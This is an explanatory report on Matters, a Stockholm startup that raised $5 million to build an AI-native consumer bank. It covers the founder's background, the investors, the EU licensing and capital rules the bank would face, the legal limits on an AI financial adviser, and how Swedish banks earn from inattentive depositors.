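# Matters, the Stockholm startup that raised $5 million to build an AI-native bank

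## Who is behind Matters and what the $5 million is for

Matters is a startup in Stockholm that plans to run a consumer bank in the European Union. Customers would pay a flat monthly fee for everyday banking and an AI adviser, and would receive as cashback some of the fees that banks normally keep. An AI adviser is software built on a language model that reads a customer's financial data and suggests what to do with their money, or does it for them. Matters is not yet a bank. It still has to apply for licences, and almost everything public about its service describes a plan.

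Its competitors would include neobanks, which offer everyday banking through an app and have no branches. The obvious example is Revolut, which already operates across Europe. Only some neobanks have their own bank licence.

### The announcement

Per Österström founded Matters in April 2026 and is its chief executive. The company worked in stealth for about six months, without telling the public what it was building. The first report, Tech.eu's *Matters emerges from stealth with $5M in pre-seed funding* (2026), appeared on 15 October and described personalised guidance and a subscription-based model. A day later, *Stockholm startup Matters raises $5m pre-seed to build an AI-native bank* (Dina, 2026) gave the details of the money and the people. Dina quotes only Österström and the company's chair, so the public account of the plan comes from the company itself.

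Matters raised the $5 million in a pre-seed round, which is a startup's first outside funding and usually comes before it has revenue or a product on sale. Investors at this stage have little to judge except the founders and the idea. Jakob Johansson, a Swedish angel investor, led the round. Angel investors put their own money into young companies, whereas venture capital funds invest money from other people and institutions. The lead investor usually negotiates the terms on which the others invest.

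Matters intends to spend the $5 million on licence applications, expansion across the EU and adding to its team of 14. It may also buy other companies. It promises to return the card fees that shops pay and the fees for exchanging currency. Österström defends this design by arguing that "banks earn more when consumers manage their money worse", and he wants a bank whose income does not depend on that.

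### Per Österström and the loan broker Sambla

Österström's record rests mainly on Sambla, a loan broker he founded in 2014. A borrower filled in one application, Sambla sent it to many lenders, and the borrower could accept or ignore their offers. Sambla did not lend money or take deposits. In a submission to the Swedish finance ministry, Sambla Group (2024) said that applying to several lenders separately registers several credit checks, which can hurt a person's credit standing, while applying through a broker registers only one.

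The service was free for borrowers because the lenders paid for it. Sambla Group's *USER AGREEMENT OMALAINA*, the terms for one of the group's Finnish brands, says that the company receives compensation from the lender if the customer signs a credit agreement, and that the amount may vary by lender. These terms date from after the sale of Sambla, but the model was normal in the trade. Finansinspektionen, the Swedish financial supervisor, wrote in its *Konsumentskyddsrapport 2022* (2022) that loan brokers receive commission from lenders and that their marketing often encourages people to refinance their loans or take new ones.

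A broker paid this way earns nothing from a customer who decides not to borrow. Finansinspektionen's *Avtal mellan långivare och förmedlare kan leda till sämre kreditprövningar* (2023) criticises some contracts between brokers and lenders for stopping the lender from contacting the customer for information needed for a proper credit check. Some brokers also required a lender to approve a certain number of loans before they would send it more applicants, which gave lenders a reason to approve people who could not afford to repay. The supervisor was describing the market and did not name Sambla.

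There is also a case for the brokers. Sambla Group cites a 2022 survey by the same supervisor which found that loans from niche banks, the smaller lenders that specialise in products such as consumer credit, were cheaper through a broker than directly from the bank. The group also says that it brokers no high-cost credit, that its typical customer has a good credit rating and earns about SEK 35,000 to 40,000 a month, and that the median interest rate on the loans it arranged from 2019 to 2024 was 9.95%. Those are Sambla's own figures, from a document arguing against stricter rules for the company. Still, someone who replaces three expensive loans with one cheaper loan is better off, and the broker has earned its commission by arranging it.

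Österström comes to Matters from a business whose income depended on people borrowing. He presumably knows from experience how a commission shapes what a company recommends. But a monthly subscription is a different business model, and his years at Sambla don't show whether he can make one profitable.

Sambla did well. Punshi (2021) reports in *Nordic Capital acquires, merges Sambla and Advisa* that it had 2019 revenue of €24 million and EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) of €7.3 million, or about 30 cents per euro of sales. Advisa, a rival with about the same revenue, made roughly one cent per euro. By February 2021 Sambla had 125 employees, worked with more than 40 banks and lenders in Sweden and had helped over 390,000 customers compare loans, according to Nordic Capital's *Sambla and Advisa combine to create a leader in online comparison services* (2021).

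That statement announced the deal in which Nordic Capital, a private equity firm, merged Sambla with Advisa and became majority owner of the combined company. Nordic Capital named two selling shareholders, Four Elements AB and Krasse & Co AB, but disclosed no price. Press reports now shorten the deal to "he sold Sambla", but how much of his own holding Österström sold, and for what sum, is not public. He stayed on after the merger, and Nordic Capital (2023) still quoted him as chief executive of Sambla Group in July 2023. By then annual sales had reached SEK 1.4 billion, compared with the SEK 575 million expected at the merger. Some of that growth came from buying other brokers, so the acquisitions mentioned in the Matters announcement fit how he has worked before. By September 2024 another chief executive was signing the group's letters.

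His old company has since moved closer to the market Matters wants to enter. In June 2026, Sambla Group received a Swedish licence to operate as a credit market company. The licence falls under the rules for credit institutions, the EU's legal term for firms that take deposits from the public and lend. The group has added a savings account, as reported in its *Sambla launches savings account expanding its personal finance offering*. It has also launched an AI assistant, Sam, which answers questions about loans, savings and household costs inside its app. The company says Sam will later take account of each user's finances and point out possible monthly savings. Sambla remains a broker and has announced nothing like a flat-fee current account, but it already has a licence, customers and a working assistant, none of which Matters has yet shown.

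### The chair and the other investors

Lars-Åke Norling chairs the board. He was chief executive of Nordnet, a Swedish savings and investment platform, from 2019 until March 2026, and joined Matters within months of leaving. Norling says he has spent his career in regulated consumer finance, though Dina mentions only his post at Nordnet. His experience there is relevant because the founder's background is in broking. Sambla Group told the ministry in 2024 that taking deposits and managing customers' money lay far from a broker's core business. A chair does not normally run the company day to day, so how much Norling's experience shapes the product will depend on whom the 14-person team hires.

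The other named investors are:

- Knut Frängsmyr, former chief operating officer of the payments company Klarna
- Douglas Stark, a co-founder of the scooter company Voi
- Johan Bladh of Röko, a Swedish group that buys and owns smaller companies
- Patrik Tran of Validio, which makes software for checking data quality
- Per Widerström of the gambling company Evoke, a former chair of Sambla

Several of these people already knew each other or were likely to. Sambla Group's *Per Widerström has been appointed new chairman of the board* shows Widerström becoming chairman while Österström was chief executive, and lists him as a board member at Nordnet, which Norling was then running. Nordic Capital had a stake in Nordnet when it bought into Sambla. These ties make the investor list a little harder for an outsider to interpret. People who have worked with a founder know him better than a stranger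 could, so their investment is some evidence of his ability. It is weaker evidence that the plan is good, because they might well have backed whatever he chose to build next.

### How far $5 million goes

Rounds raised by five other startups give a sense of scale. The most similar company is Extraordinary Money, a Melbourne startup building AI-native consumer finance products. Its team came from the Australian digital bank Up, and it was applying for licences and planned to launch within 12 months, according to FinTech Australia's *Former Up Bank team raises $4 million for AI finance startup*. In Sweden, Solace Care helps families with the administration that follows a death and sells its service through insurers, according to Hannasdotter's *Death tech-bolag tar in 23 miljoner* (2026). The other three sell to financial firms rather than the public. Porters automates back-office work, according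 to Financial IT's *Porters Raises €2.7M Pre-Seed to Build the AI-Native Back Office* (2026). Light Frame makes banking software and had launched two years before *Ex-Alpian CEO raises another $5.1 million* (2026) was published. Maximum is building what it calls an operating system for banks, and its founder had already sold two companies, according to PYMNTS's *Maximum Emerges From Stealth With $30 Million to Build AI Banking OS* (2026).

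| Company | Round | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solace Care | Pre-seed, August 2026 | €2.1 million | Hannasdotter |
| Porters | Pre-seed, February 2026 | €2.7 million | Financial IT |
| Extraordinary Money | Pre-seed | $4 million (US or Australian dollars not specified) | FinTech Australia |
| Matters | Pre-seed, October 2026 | $5 million | Dina |
| Light Frame | Later round, November 2026 | $5.1 million | *Ex-Alpian CEO raises another $5.1 million* |
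| Maximum | Seed, August 2026 | $30 million | PYMNTS |

Matters raised the largest of the four pre-seed rounds. Its round is modestly larger than Extraordinary Money's if that company's $4 million is in US dollars, and much larger if it is in Australian dollars. Six announcements are too few to establish an average, and small rounds may be missing because companies have less reason to publicise them. Still, the table suggests that $5 million is a good size for a first round and ordinary for a financial startup at a slightly later stage.

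Every named investor in Matters is an individual, whereas venture capital firms led the rounds of Solace Care, Porters and Extraordinary Money. This may have suited Österström, who could raise the money from people he knew, but individuals are less likely than funds to have tens of millions in reserve for later rounds.

Matters will almost certainly need further rounds. If one employee costs $100,000 a year in salary, taxes and office space (an illustrative figure, not the company's), fourteen people cost $1.4 million a year. The $5 million would then last about three and a half years if the company hired nobody and bought nothing, or less than two years with twice the team. The capital requirement is a tighter limit. Sambla Group's 2024 submission gives €5 million as the minimum for a credit institution, which is more than the entire round whenever a euro is worth more than a dollar. Acquisitions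 also look hard to afford, unless the target is very small or its owners accept shares in Matters as payment. The round can plausibly pay for a first product and the work of applying for licences, but it cannot pay for a full bank.

### What Matters has not disclosed

Matters has not said which licences it will seek or which countries it will enter first. Other basic facts are also missing from the public record:

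- **The valuation.** Without it nobody outside can tell what share of the company the investors received. Solace Care's round came with a valuation of about SEK 110 million, which means that its investors bought between 17% and 21%, depending on whether that figure includes the new money.
- **The monthly price.** A flat fee of €3 and one of €15 would attract different customers and leave very different sums to run a bank on.
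- **The AI models.** Matters may rent a model from one of the large AI companies, adapt one with downloadable weights, or combine several. The choice affects what each conversation costs and who else handles customers' financial data.
- **The interest on deposits.** A bank earns interest on the money its customers leave with it and passes on only part of that, or none. The announcement promises to return card and currency fees and does not mention this income. If Matters keeps it, the monthly fee would not be its only source of revenue.

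None of this is unusual for a six-month-old company, and Matters may not have decided some of it yet. It would be hard for the company to set a price, for example, before choosing its first country.

In mid-October Matters said its first consumer product would launch "in the coming weeks". Searches of the news and the web up to 6 December 2026, about seven weeks later, found no report of a launch. This is only weak evidence of a delay, because a trial with a few invited users could easily have gone unreported. The announcement also doesn't specify the product. Matters has yet to apply for licences, so it is unlikely to begin with its own bank account. An app that gives advice on accounts customers hold elsewhere would be a more natural start.

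## Which licences the planned bank would need

Matters has not said which licences it will seek. Its plan combines holding money, making payments, giving advice and perhaps arranging loans, which the law treats as separate services. A company can offer some of these with a limited licence that is fairly quick to get, but needs a full banking licence for others.

### What makes a company a bank

A company is a bank, or credit institution, if it both takes deposits and makes loans. The bank owes customers the money they deposit but may lend it to others, so customers depend on those loans being sound. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013), which governs bank licensing, bars other companies from running a deposit-taking business. Every EU country has a deposit insurance scheme that repays customers of a failed bank up to €100,000 each, or about the same in local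 currency.

Sweden distinguishes between banking business and financing business. According to Finansinspektionen's *Banking or financing business*, banking business includes processing payments through general payment systems and receiving money that the customer can get back within 30 days. Financing business includes taking repayable money from the public and granting loans. A credit market company, which Sambla Group became in June 2026, has permission for financing business. An everyday account for receiving a salary and paying bills is banking business, so the complete version of Matters would presumably need a bank's licence.

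An e-money institution can look much the same as a bank to a customer. It takes in money and issues a balance that the customer can spend by card or transfer, or redeem at face value at any time. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/110/EC* (2009) states that this balance is not a deposit. The institution may not lend the money out and must safeguard it, for instance by keeping it in a separate bank account or in low-risk assets. If the institution fails, its customers have a claim on the safeguarded money, but they may have to wait for it, and no insurance scheme covers a shortfall.

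The same directive bans interest on e-money, along with any other benefit that grows with the time a customer holds it. Under that rule, Matters could offer cashback on card purchases, which depends on spending, but not a savings account that pays interest. An adviser that urged people to save would therefore have to send the savings to another company.

A payment institution can run payment accounts, issue cards and carry out transfers, but it cannot issue e-money, and customers' money may pass through its accounts only for payments. Two related services do not involve holding customers' money. An account information service reads a customer's accounts at other banks with the customer's consent, and a payment initiation service starts a transfer from an account at another bank.

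Finally, a company can put its own brand on accounts held at a partner bank. According to Finansinspektionen's *Payment services*, a firm that acts only as an agent needs no authorisation of its own, but the licensed firm it works for must register it. Deposit insurance then protects the customer through the partner bank, provided that the money reaches a deposit account there. Any money the customer already keeps at that bank counts towards the same €100,000 limit. The drawback is that the startup depends on the partner, which can change its terms, refuse a product or end the contract.

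The starting capital amounts below for payment firms come from *Payment Service Providers*, the licensing part of PSD2, the current payment services directive. The other amounts come from the banking and e-money directives.

| Type of company | What it may do | Minimum starting capital | Deposit insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit institution | Take deposits, lend and make payments | €5 million, or at least €1 million for categories that a country exempts | Yes, up to €100,000 per customer |
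| E-money institution | Hold balances for spending, issue cards and make payments | €350,000 | No, but it must safeguard the money |
| Payment institution | Run payment accounts, issue cards and make transfers | €125,000, or €50,000 for payment initiation alone and €20,000 for money remittance alone | No, but it must safeguard the money |
| Account information service | Read accounts at other banks | None, but it needs liability insurance or a similar guarantee | It holds no money; the accounts it reads keep their own protection |
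| App with a partner bank | Offer the partner's accounts under its own brand | None for an agent | Yes, through the partner bank |

The rules for non-banks are about to change. A third payment services directive (PSD3) and a directly applicable Payment Services Regulation (PSR) will replace PSD2 and the e-money directive with one framework (Morrison Foerster, *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation*, 2026). Neither is law yet. The Council, where the member states' governments vote, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0, but Parliament's second reading, signature and publication remained, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026) lists no vote on the package among the highlights of Parliament's late-November session.

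Once the texts are published, countries will have 21 months to write the directive into national law, and the regulation will take effect in stages after 18 to 21 months, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*. Even if the texts were published in January 2027, the new rules would not fully apply before autumn 2028. Matters will almost certainly apply for its first licences under the old rules and then have to adapt to the new ones.

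### The $5 million against the €5 million

At an illustrative rate of $1.15 to the euro, $5 million is about €4.35 million, which is €650,000 less than the €5 million starting capital of a credit institution. The funding would be worth €4.55 million at $1.10 and €4.17 million at $1.20.

Matters would need to raise more than the €650,000 shortfall, because EU capital rules do not let a bank's own funds, roughly its shareholders' money after losses, fall below the amount required when it got its licence. A bank that opened with exactly €5 million would breach this rule with its first loss. The owners therefore have to put in €5 million plus everything the bank will lose before it makes a profit.

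Matters will also have spent some of the round by then. At the illustrative $100,000 per employee used earlier, the present team costs $1.4 million a year. If preparing the application and waiting for a decision took 18 months, Matters would spend $2.1 million and have $2.9 million left, or about €2.5 million, which is half the capital it would need when licensed. It would need more people by then, since a bank must have its own risk, compliance and internal audit staff.

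The bank would need still more capital as it grew. Suppose 100,000 customers each deposited €3,000, giving the bank €300 million. Under the EU's leverage ratio, a bank must have capital equal to at least 3% of its total assets, with few exceptions. Matters would therefore need €9 million in capital, even if it left all the deposits at the central bank instead of lending them.

Lending adds a second capital test, in which riskier assets count for more. If the bank lent half of the €300 million as ordinary unsecured consumer loans, those €150 million of loans would count as €112.5 million of risk-weighted assets at the standard 75% risk weight. The bank would then need about €11.8 million of capital to meet the basic 8% requirement and the standard 2.5% buffer. Operational risk and national buffers would increase that amount.

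An e-money licence is much cheaper to start with. The €350,000 minimum capital is about 8% of the round at $1.15 to the euro. But an e-money institution must keep own funds of at least 2% of customers' average balances, which would be €6 million on the same €300 million. The 2% rule requires more than the €350,000 minimum once balances pass €17.5 million, which takes fewer than 6,000 customers with €3,000 each. People tend to keep less in a spending account than in a savings account, so Matters might reach that point later. The round could pay for an e-money institution's launch and early growth, and then Matters would have to raise more.

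Finansinspektionen (2025) gives two ways of calculating ongoing capital for payment institutions. One is 10% of a year's fixed costs. For fixed costs of $1.4 million, that is about €122,000, just under the €125,000 minimum. The other is based on average monthly payment volume. If 50,000 customers each made payments of €1,000 a month, the volume would be €50 million. The institution would need 4% of the first €5 million, 2.5% of the next €5 million and 1% of the remaining €40 million, or €725,000 in total. The choice of method therefore makes a large difference to the capital required of a company with few employees and many card payments.

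An account information service is the cheapest option because the company never holds customers' money. Sweden used to let small payment firms register instead of obtaining full authorisation, and *Payment services* still describes that exemption. Under the amended rules, as summarised in Finansinspektionen's *Regulations and general guidelines governing payment institutions and registered payment service providers*, only account information services can register. The similar exemption for small e-money issuers is also gone, according to the amended rules in Finansinspektionen (2011).

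The application fees are small compared with the required starting capital and not closely tied to it. Finansinspektionen charges SEK 1.5 million for a bank and SEK 405,000 for a payment institution. An e-money institution needs almost three times a payment institution's starting capital but pays only SEK 217,000, according to Finansinspektionen's *Electronic money*. The fee for registered status is SEK 232,500.

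The $5 million round can cover an account information service, a payment institution or an e-money institution, with most of the money left for building the product, but it cannot cover an ordinary Swedish bank. Buying a company that already has a licence would save some time, but the supervisor would still review the purchase. Under the e-money directive, a buyer must notify the authorities before its stake reaches 20%, 30% or 50%, and they can oppose a purchase that threatens sound management. Similar checks apply to anyone buying a bank.

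### Applying in Sweden

Finansinspektionen looks at an applicant's owners, management, business plan and capital. It checks the owners because they can push a bank to take risks with other people's money. A bank applicant must disclose everyone with a qualifying holding, which normally means 10% or more of the shares or votes. If nobody has that much, it must name its 20 largest shareholders. Finansinspektionen must refuse the licence if it is not satisfied that the owners are suitable.

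Finansinspektionen (2025) says it collects information on the owners of payment and e-money firms from the police, the tax agency, the company register, the debt enforcement authority and credit assessment firms. All the named investors in Matters are individuals, so the authorities would have few layers of holding companies to look through. Without a published valuation or share register, outsiders cannot tell which of them besides Österström would cross the 10% threshold.

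At least two people must actually direct a bank's business, and its board and managers need the right reputation, knowledge and experience. Österström is the only executive named in the October announcement. Norling's experience should help when the board is assessed, but a chair is unlikely to count as the second manager. Matters may already have a suitable second manager among its 14 people.

The business plan has to describe the types of business the bank intends to carry out and how it will organise them. The authorities may not reject an applicant because the country already has enough banks, but they can ask whether the plan is financially viable. Matters would therefore have to provide the monthly price, the expected number of customers and the treatment of interest on deposits. An applicant that intends to give financial advice has to submit further information. A payment institution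 must notify Finansinspektionen of certain outsourcing agreements at least a month before they take effect, and these could well include an agreement to rent a language model from another company.

According to Finansinspektionen's *Apply for authorisation*, the authority registers the application, gives it a reference number and appoints an administrator. The applicant pays the fee after receiving a letter from the administrator, who then checks the file, asks for anything missing and may bring in specialists or consult other authorities. Finansinspektionen promises a decision within six months for a bank and three months for a payment or e-money institution.

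Those periods start only when the application is complete and the fee paid. EU law sets an outer limit of 12 months from the day a bank's application arrives, excluding the time spent writing it. SaveLend Group, a Swedish lending company preparing to apply as a credit market company, reported that recent applications had taken about six months on average. A guide to Finland by Global Law Experts gives 12 to 24 months as typical for a bank, 4 to 12 for an e-money institution and 3 to 9 for a payment institution. The Finnish figures apply less directly to Stockholm, but they are probably closer to what a founder experiences than the official deadline. Applying too early also carries a risk, since the authorities may withdraw a bank licence that its holder does not use within 12 months.

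In mid-October, the first product was due "in the coming weeks". If Matters applied for registration as an account information service only after the announcement, a decision that took three months would arrive in mid-January 2027 at the earliest. To launch sooner, Matters would need to have applied while in stealth, to connect to banks through a licensed company, or to begin with an app that reads no bank accounts. The third option would give the adviser much less data, unless customers typed in or uploaded their own figures.

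Northmill shows one Swedish route to a full bank. It was already a supervised consumer credit company and registered payment provider, with 200,000 users of its credit and insurance products, when it prepared to add savings accounts, cards and transfers as a bank. It too needed at least €5 million of initial capital, but unlike Matters, it applied with lending income and a record that the supervisor could examine.

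Zinova, a more recent Swedish entrant, is building a bank for small companies. Andersen (2026), in *Småföretagare är fullständigt underbetjänade*, reports that a few pilot customers were using its analysis platform in September 2026, before Zinova offered accounts, payments or cards. Andersen mentions no licence, so Zinova doesn't show that a new bank of this kind can get one in Sweden.

### Other EU countries and the example of Revolut

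A bank licensed in one EU country can operate in the others, an arrangement known as passporting. It can open a branch in another member state without a new licence or separate capital for the branch, but must first notify its home supervisor, which informs the host country. It can also serve customers there without a branch. Payment institutions have a comparable system, and Finansinspektionen provides separate forms for working through an agent, a branch or cross-border services.

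The home country's deposit insurance also covers a bank's foreign branches, so a Finnish customer of a Swedish bank's branch would have a claim on the Swedish scheme. Consumer law is harder to deal with across borders, since many of the rules on marketing and lending are those of the customer's country. An AI adviser that works well in Sweden would also need to handle Finnish taxes and Spanish pensions, so adapting to a country may be harder than getting permission to enter it.

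Revolut took a gradual route: it launched in London in 2015 and grew as an e-money business, with safeguarded balances instead of insured deposits. In December 2018 the European Central Bank granted it a specialised bank licence in Lithuania. The ECB decides on bank licences throughout the euro area, on a proposal from the national supervisor; FIN-FSA's *Credit institutions* describes this process for Finland. Sweden is outside the euro area, so its own supervisor, Finansinspektionen, decides.

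Lithuania's specialised licence uses the exception in the banking directive and requires €1 million of starting capital instead of €5 million. Revolut replaced its specialised licence with a full one in December 2021, began offering bank accounts in Sweden early in 2022 and merged its EU e-money company into the bank that summer. Lithuania's deposit insurance scheme covered the deposits of Revolut's Swedish customers. Revolut waited longer in the UK, where it applied in 2021 and obtained a licence, with restrictions, only in July 2024.

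Matters could in theory follow Revolut to Lithuania, because its round is well above the €1 million required. But a bank must have its head office in the country where it is registered, so a letterbox company in Vilnius would not be enough. The ongoing capital rules would also apply in full. By the time Revolut received its specialised licence, it had raised more than $300 million and had millions of customers. The useful part of its example is that it started with e-money, then obtained a limited bank licence and later a full one, with new investment at each stage. Revolut took more than six years to get from its first product to an insured account in Sweden.

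### When the adviser's words need a licence

The rules for what the AI adviser may say depend on the product it recommends, how personal the recommendation is and whether the company then carries it out. The licence for the account does not determine this, and EU law has no general category called "financial guidance". Four remarks that such an adviser might make fall under different laws.

The simplest suggestion is "move 2,000 kronor to savings". An ordinary savings account is not a financial instrument, the legal term for shares, bonds, fund units and similar investments. Suggesting a deposit into one is therefore not investment advice, even if the software has studied the customer's spending first. Reading accounts at other banks to make the suggestion requires an account information service. Making the transfer from another bank would be payment initiation, and the customer would have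 to authorise it.

Some apps offer "savings" that are really units in a money market fund, which invests in short-term debt. Those units are financial instruments, so the same sentence about 2,000 kronor could become investment advice if it referred to them. Matters would need to know exactly which product is behind every savings button its adviser can point to.

Telling a customer to "buy this index fund" is the clearest case of investment advice. MiFID II, the EU directive on investment services, defines investment advice as personal recommendations to a client about one or more transactions in financial instruments, whether or not the client asked for them. A recommendation is personal if the firm presents it as suitable for that client or bases it on the client's circumstances. An article explaining that index funds usually charge less than actively managed ones is general information.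 An adviser that reads a customer's salary, rent and savings and then names a fund is giving investment advice, and a disclaimer at the bottom of the screen would do little to change that.

The firm must then ask about the customer's knowledge and experience, finances, aims, tolerance for risk and ability to bear losses. It may recommend only what suits the customer, and must explain in writing why it does. The firm remains responsible for the advice when software gives it, including when another company trained the model. EU rules require at least €75,000 in capital from an investment firm that gives advice and holds no client money, so Matters could afford this permission. It could also work on behalf of a licensed investment firm, or eventually add investment services to a bank licence.

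It is hard to keep a language model from giving investment advice that requires a licence. A conventional app shows the screens that its designers approved, but a chatbot asked "which of these would you pick?" can name a fund in a sentence that no one at the company wrote. Matters would have to either block such answers reliably or obtain the licence and make every answer meet its standard. The European Parliament unexpectedly voted down new protection and transparency rules for retail investors in November 2026, as reported in dpa-AFX's *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger* (2026). Matters would therefore still need to plan for the existing definition of advice and the duties that come with it.

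Advice to refinance with a particular lender falls under credit law. The new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, treats a personal recommendation about a credit agreement by a lender or credit intermediary as an advisory service. An intermediary is, broadly, a business paid to present credit offers to consumers, help them apply or conclude agreements for the lender. The adviser has to gather enough information about the customer's finances and needs, consider a sufficiently large number of loans in its range, act in the customer's best interests and make clear which products it has considered.

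Charging a flat monthly fee might not take Matters outside these rules. The definition requires payment but doesn't limit it to a lender's commission, so a regulator could reasonably count the subscription. Advising a customer to pay off their most expensive loan first, without naming a lender or starting an application, is much less likely to be covered. Refinancing a mortgage would bring in a further set of rules.

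In Sweden, the third of these four remarks could prove the most expensive to act on. SaveLend Group was preparing to apply for the same licence that Sambla now holds, under transitional rules that let existing operators continue in the meantime. A new company cannot rely on those rules. If the adviser matched Swedish customers with lenders, Matters might therefore need the credit institution's licence, and the €5 million it requires, before taking any deposits. This is an inference from the two cases, so the company would want a firm answer from Finansinspektionen before building the feature.

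The fourth remark, "your application has been declined", is a refusal made with no person involved. Matters has not announced any lending, so this would arise only if it added loans or an overdraft, or scored customers for other lenders. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The law's introduction lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still automate the decision if that is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the customer explicitly consents. If it relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the customer reach a person, give their view and contest the decision.

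The Court of Justice of the EU broadened this rule in December 2023. A lender had turned down a customer after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A company in SCHUFA's position must therefore comply with Article 22 itself and cannot leave that to its clients.

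The ruling would be relevant to Matters even if it made no loans itself. If its software rated each customer's ability to repay and a partner lender rejected nearly everyone below a certain rating, Matters could count in law as making the decision. Choosing which lenders each customer sees is less clearly a decision, but it would come closer to being one if it in effect shut people out of credit.

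The Consumer Credit Directive also lets customers ask for human intervention, a clear explanation of the assessment and a review of the decision when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. The lender must tell rejected applicants that it used automated processing, and it may not use social media data or sensitive information such as health data.

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, control data quality, keep technical records and design for human oversight, and lenders that use the systems will have duties too. The EU has postponed these obligations to 2 December 2027. A credit-scoring system already in use before then will generally be covered only after a significant change in its design,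 so a lender that kept updating its model would probably have to comply before long. An AI adviser that only helps with budgets is not on the high-risk list, but people must be able to tell that they are talking to an AI system.

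## Do banks earn more when customers manage money badly?

The case for Matters rests on Österström's statement that "banks earn more when consumers manage their money worse", which Dina reports without supporting figures. The statement could refer to individual customers or to the whole industry. A bank may well earn more from a careless customer than from a careful one, but banks as a group would gain nothing from carelessness if competition forced them to use the extra income to offer free accounts and other low prices.

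To justify a new kind of bank, the argument needs four premises:

- Customers' mistakes raise a bank's income.
- The extra income exceeds what the same mistakes cost the bank, mainly in loans that customers fail to repay.
- Banks keep the difference instead of competing it away.
- Customers who learn about this would move to a bank that charges openly.

The evidence on deposits supports Österström well. Loans are a harder case, and the argument is weakest on whether customers would actually move.

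### What a mistake does to each kind of income

A mistake here means that a customer pays more or earns less than they could have with a little attention. Its effect on the bank depends on the type of income.

| Income | Typical mistake | Effect on the bank's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit margin: what the bank earns on deposits minus the interest it pays | Leaving savings in an account with almost no interest | Raises it, with no risk of a loan going bad |
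| Interest on consumer loans | Accepting the first offer, or borrowing for longer than necessary | Raises it, until the customer can no longer repay |
| Avoidable fees: charges that an attentive customer escapes | Paying a card bill late | Raises it, though late payment can also be a sign of coming default |
| Currency mark-up: the percentage added to the exchange rate | Paying abroad with an expensive card | Raises it |
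| Interchange fee: the card-issuing bank's part of a shop's card charge | Buying things on impulse | Raises it, but so does any sensible purchase |

Interest is usually a bank's largest source of income. Swedish banks had net interest income (interest earned minus interest paid) of 109 billion kronor in the first half of 2026 and a net profit of 62 billion, according to Finansinspektionen figures cited in *Bankerna tjänar miljarder* (Habbe, 2026). SEB, one of the largest banks, earned 10.9 billion kronor in net interest in the third quarter and 6.7 billion in net commissions, which include card fees, according to Realtid's *SEB tjänar mer på räntorna* (2026). These totals include business customers and don't separate out income from customers' mistakes.

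The Swedish evidence of costly inattention is clearest for the deposit margin, which is not among the fees Matters has promised to return.

### What Swedish savers give up

The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, announced in *Styrräntan höjs till 2 procent* (2026) that it was raising its policy rate to 2%. The rate had been 1.75%, and this was the first increase in more than three years, according to Morningstar's *Sweden's Central Bank Latest to Lift Rates in Response to War* (2026). The policy rate is a reasonable measure of what a bank can earn on a deposit without risk, because the bank can place the money at the central bank for about that rate.

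Gullström (2026) reports in *Räntan höjdes* that after the increase, the big banks' ordinary savings accounts paid between 0.05% and 0.25%, while niche banks paid about ten times as much. A saver with 100,000 kronor at a big bank receives between 50 and 250 kronor a year. The bank can earn about 2,000 kronor on the same money, which leaves a deposit margin of at least 1,750 kronor before the cost of running the account. Habbe writes in *Är du storbankskund?* (2026) that keeping savings at a big bank costs several thousand kronor a year. Losing that much takes fairly large savings. At a difference of 1.5 percentage points, someone with 200,000 kronor loses 3,000 a year.

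Swedish households had 2,977 billion kronor in deposits in October 2026, 74% of it in accounts with free withdrawals, such as salary accounts and ordinary savings accounts, according to the Statistics Sweden data in Hannasdotter's *Sverige bland EU-länderna där spararnas ränta sjönk mest* (2026). The average rate on new deposits was 0.48%. When the Riksbank raised its rate by 0.25 percentage points, the large mortgage lenders raised their variable rates by the same amount, but savings rates rose by only 0.11 points on average. SEB and Handelsbanken left their savings rates unchanged.

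The European Banking Authority measures what banks actually pay, including on salary accounts that earn no interest. Colliander (2026), in *Svenska bankernas sparränta rasar*, calculates from its data that Swedish banks paid households 0.72% interest on their deposits in June 2026, down from 1.12% a year earlier. The average across the European Economic Area was 1.09%. Norwegian banks paid 2.71% and Danish banks 0.52%, but countries with their own currencies also have their own central bank rates, so the ranking is a poor guide to how attentive each country's savers are. Sweden's own policy rate is a more useful comparison. Before November it was about one percentage point above what Swedish banks paid, a gap worth roughly 30 billion kronor a year before costs on deposits of 2,977 billion kronor.

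Only part of those 30 billion kronor comes from customers' mistakes, and the published totals don't show how much. Money that arrives on payday and goes to rent a week later would earn almost nothing in any account, so keeping it in a salary account is sensible. A customer may also accept a low rate to have everything in one app. But leaving money in an ordinary account for years is a mistake when an equally safe account pays more.

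Colliander also attributes the low rates to how Nordic banks fund themselves. They borrow more on the financial markets than most European banks do, so they depend less on household deposits and have less need to attract savers with a good rate. They would still lose deposits if savers reacted to the low rates, but most savers evidently don't.

### Why depositors stay

The best evidence on savers who do not react comes from the United States. *Dynamic Competition for Sleepy Deposits* (Egan, Hortaçsu and colleagues, 2025) uses records from Fiserv, which runs account software for banks. The first version covered 12 million accounts at 89 banks and credit unions, and the data now cover more than 900 banks. In a typical year, only 5% to 15% of accounts were new, and the average account lasted eight or nine years. Turnover was higher for large accounts and business accounts, and lower for those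 of elderly people.

Only 17% of account closures involved a customer who reported switching to a bank with better terms, according to *Bank Competition and Inattentive Depositors* (2026), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. More closures occurred because the customer had moved house or died.

The researchers then built a model in which each depositor is either awake or asleep in a given year. Awake depositors compare banks and choose the best, while sleeping depositors stay where they are. A bank can offer a high interest rate to attract awake depositors, who will probably fall asleep and stay for years, or a low rate to earn more from everyone already asleep. The researchers used the data to estimate which effect is stronger, because theory alone can't determine it.

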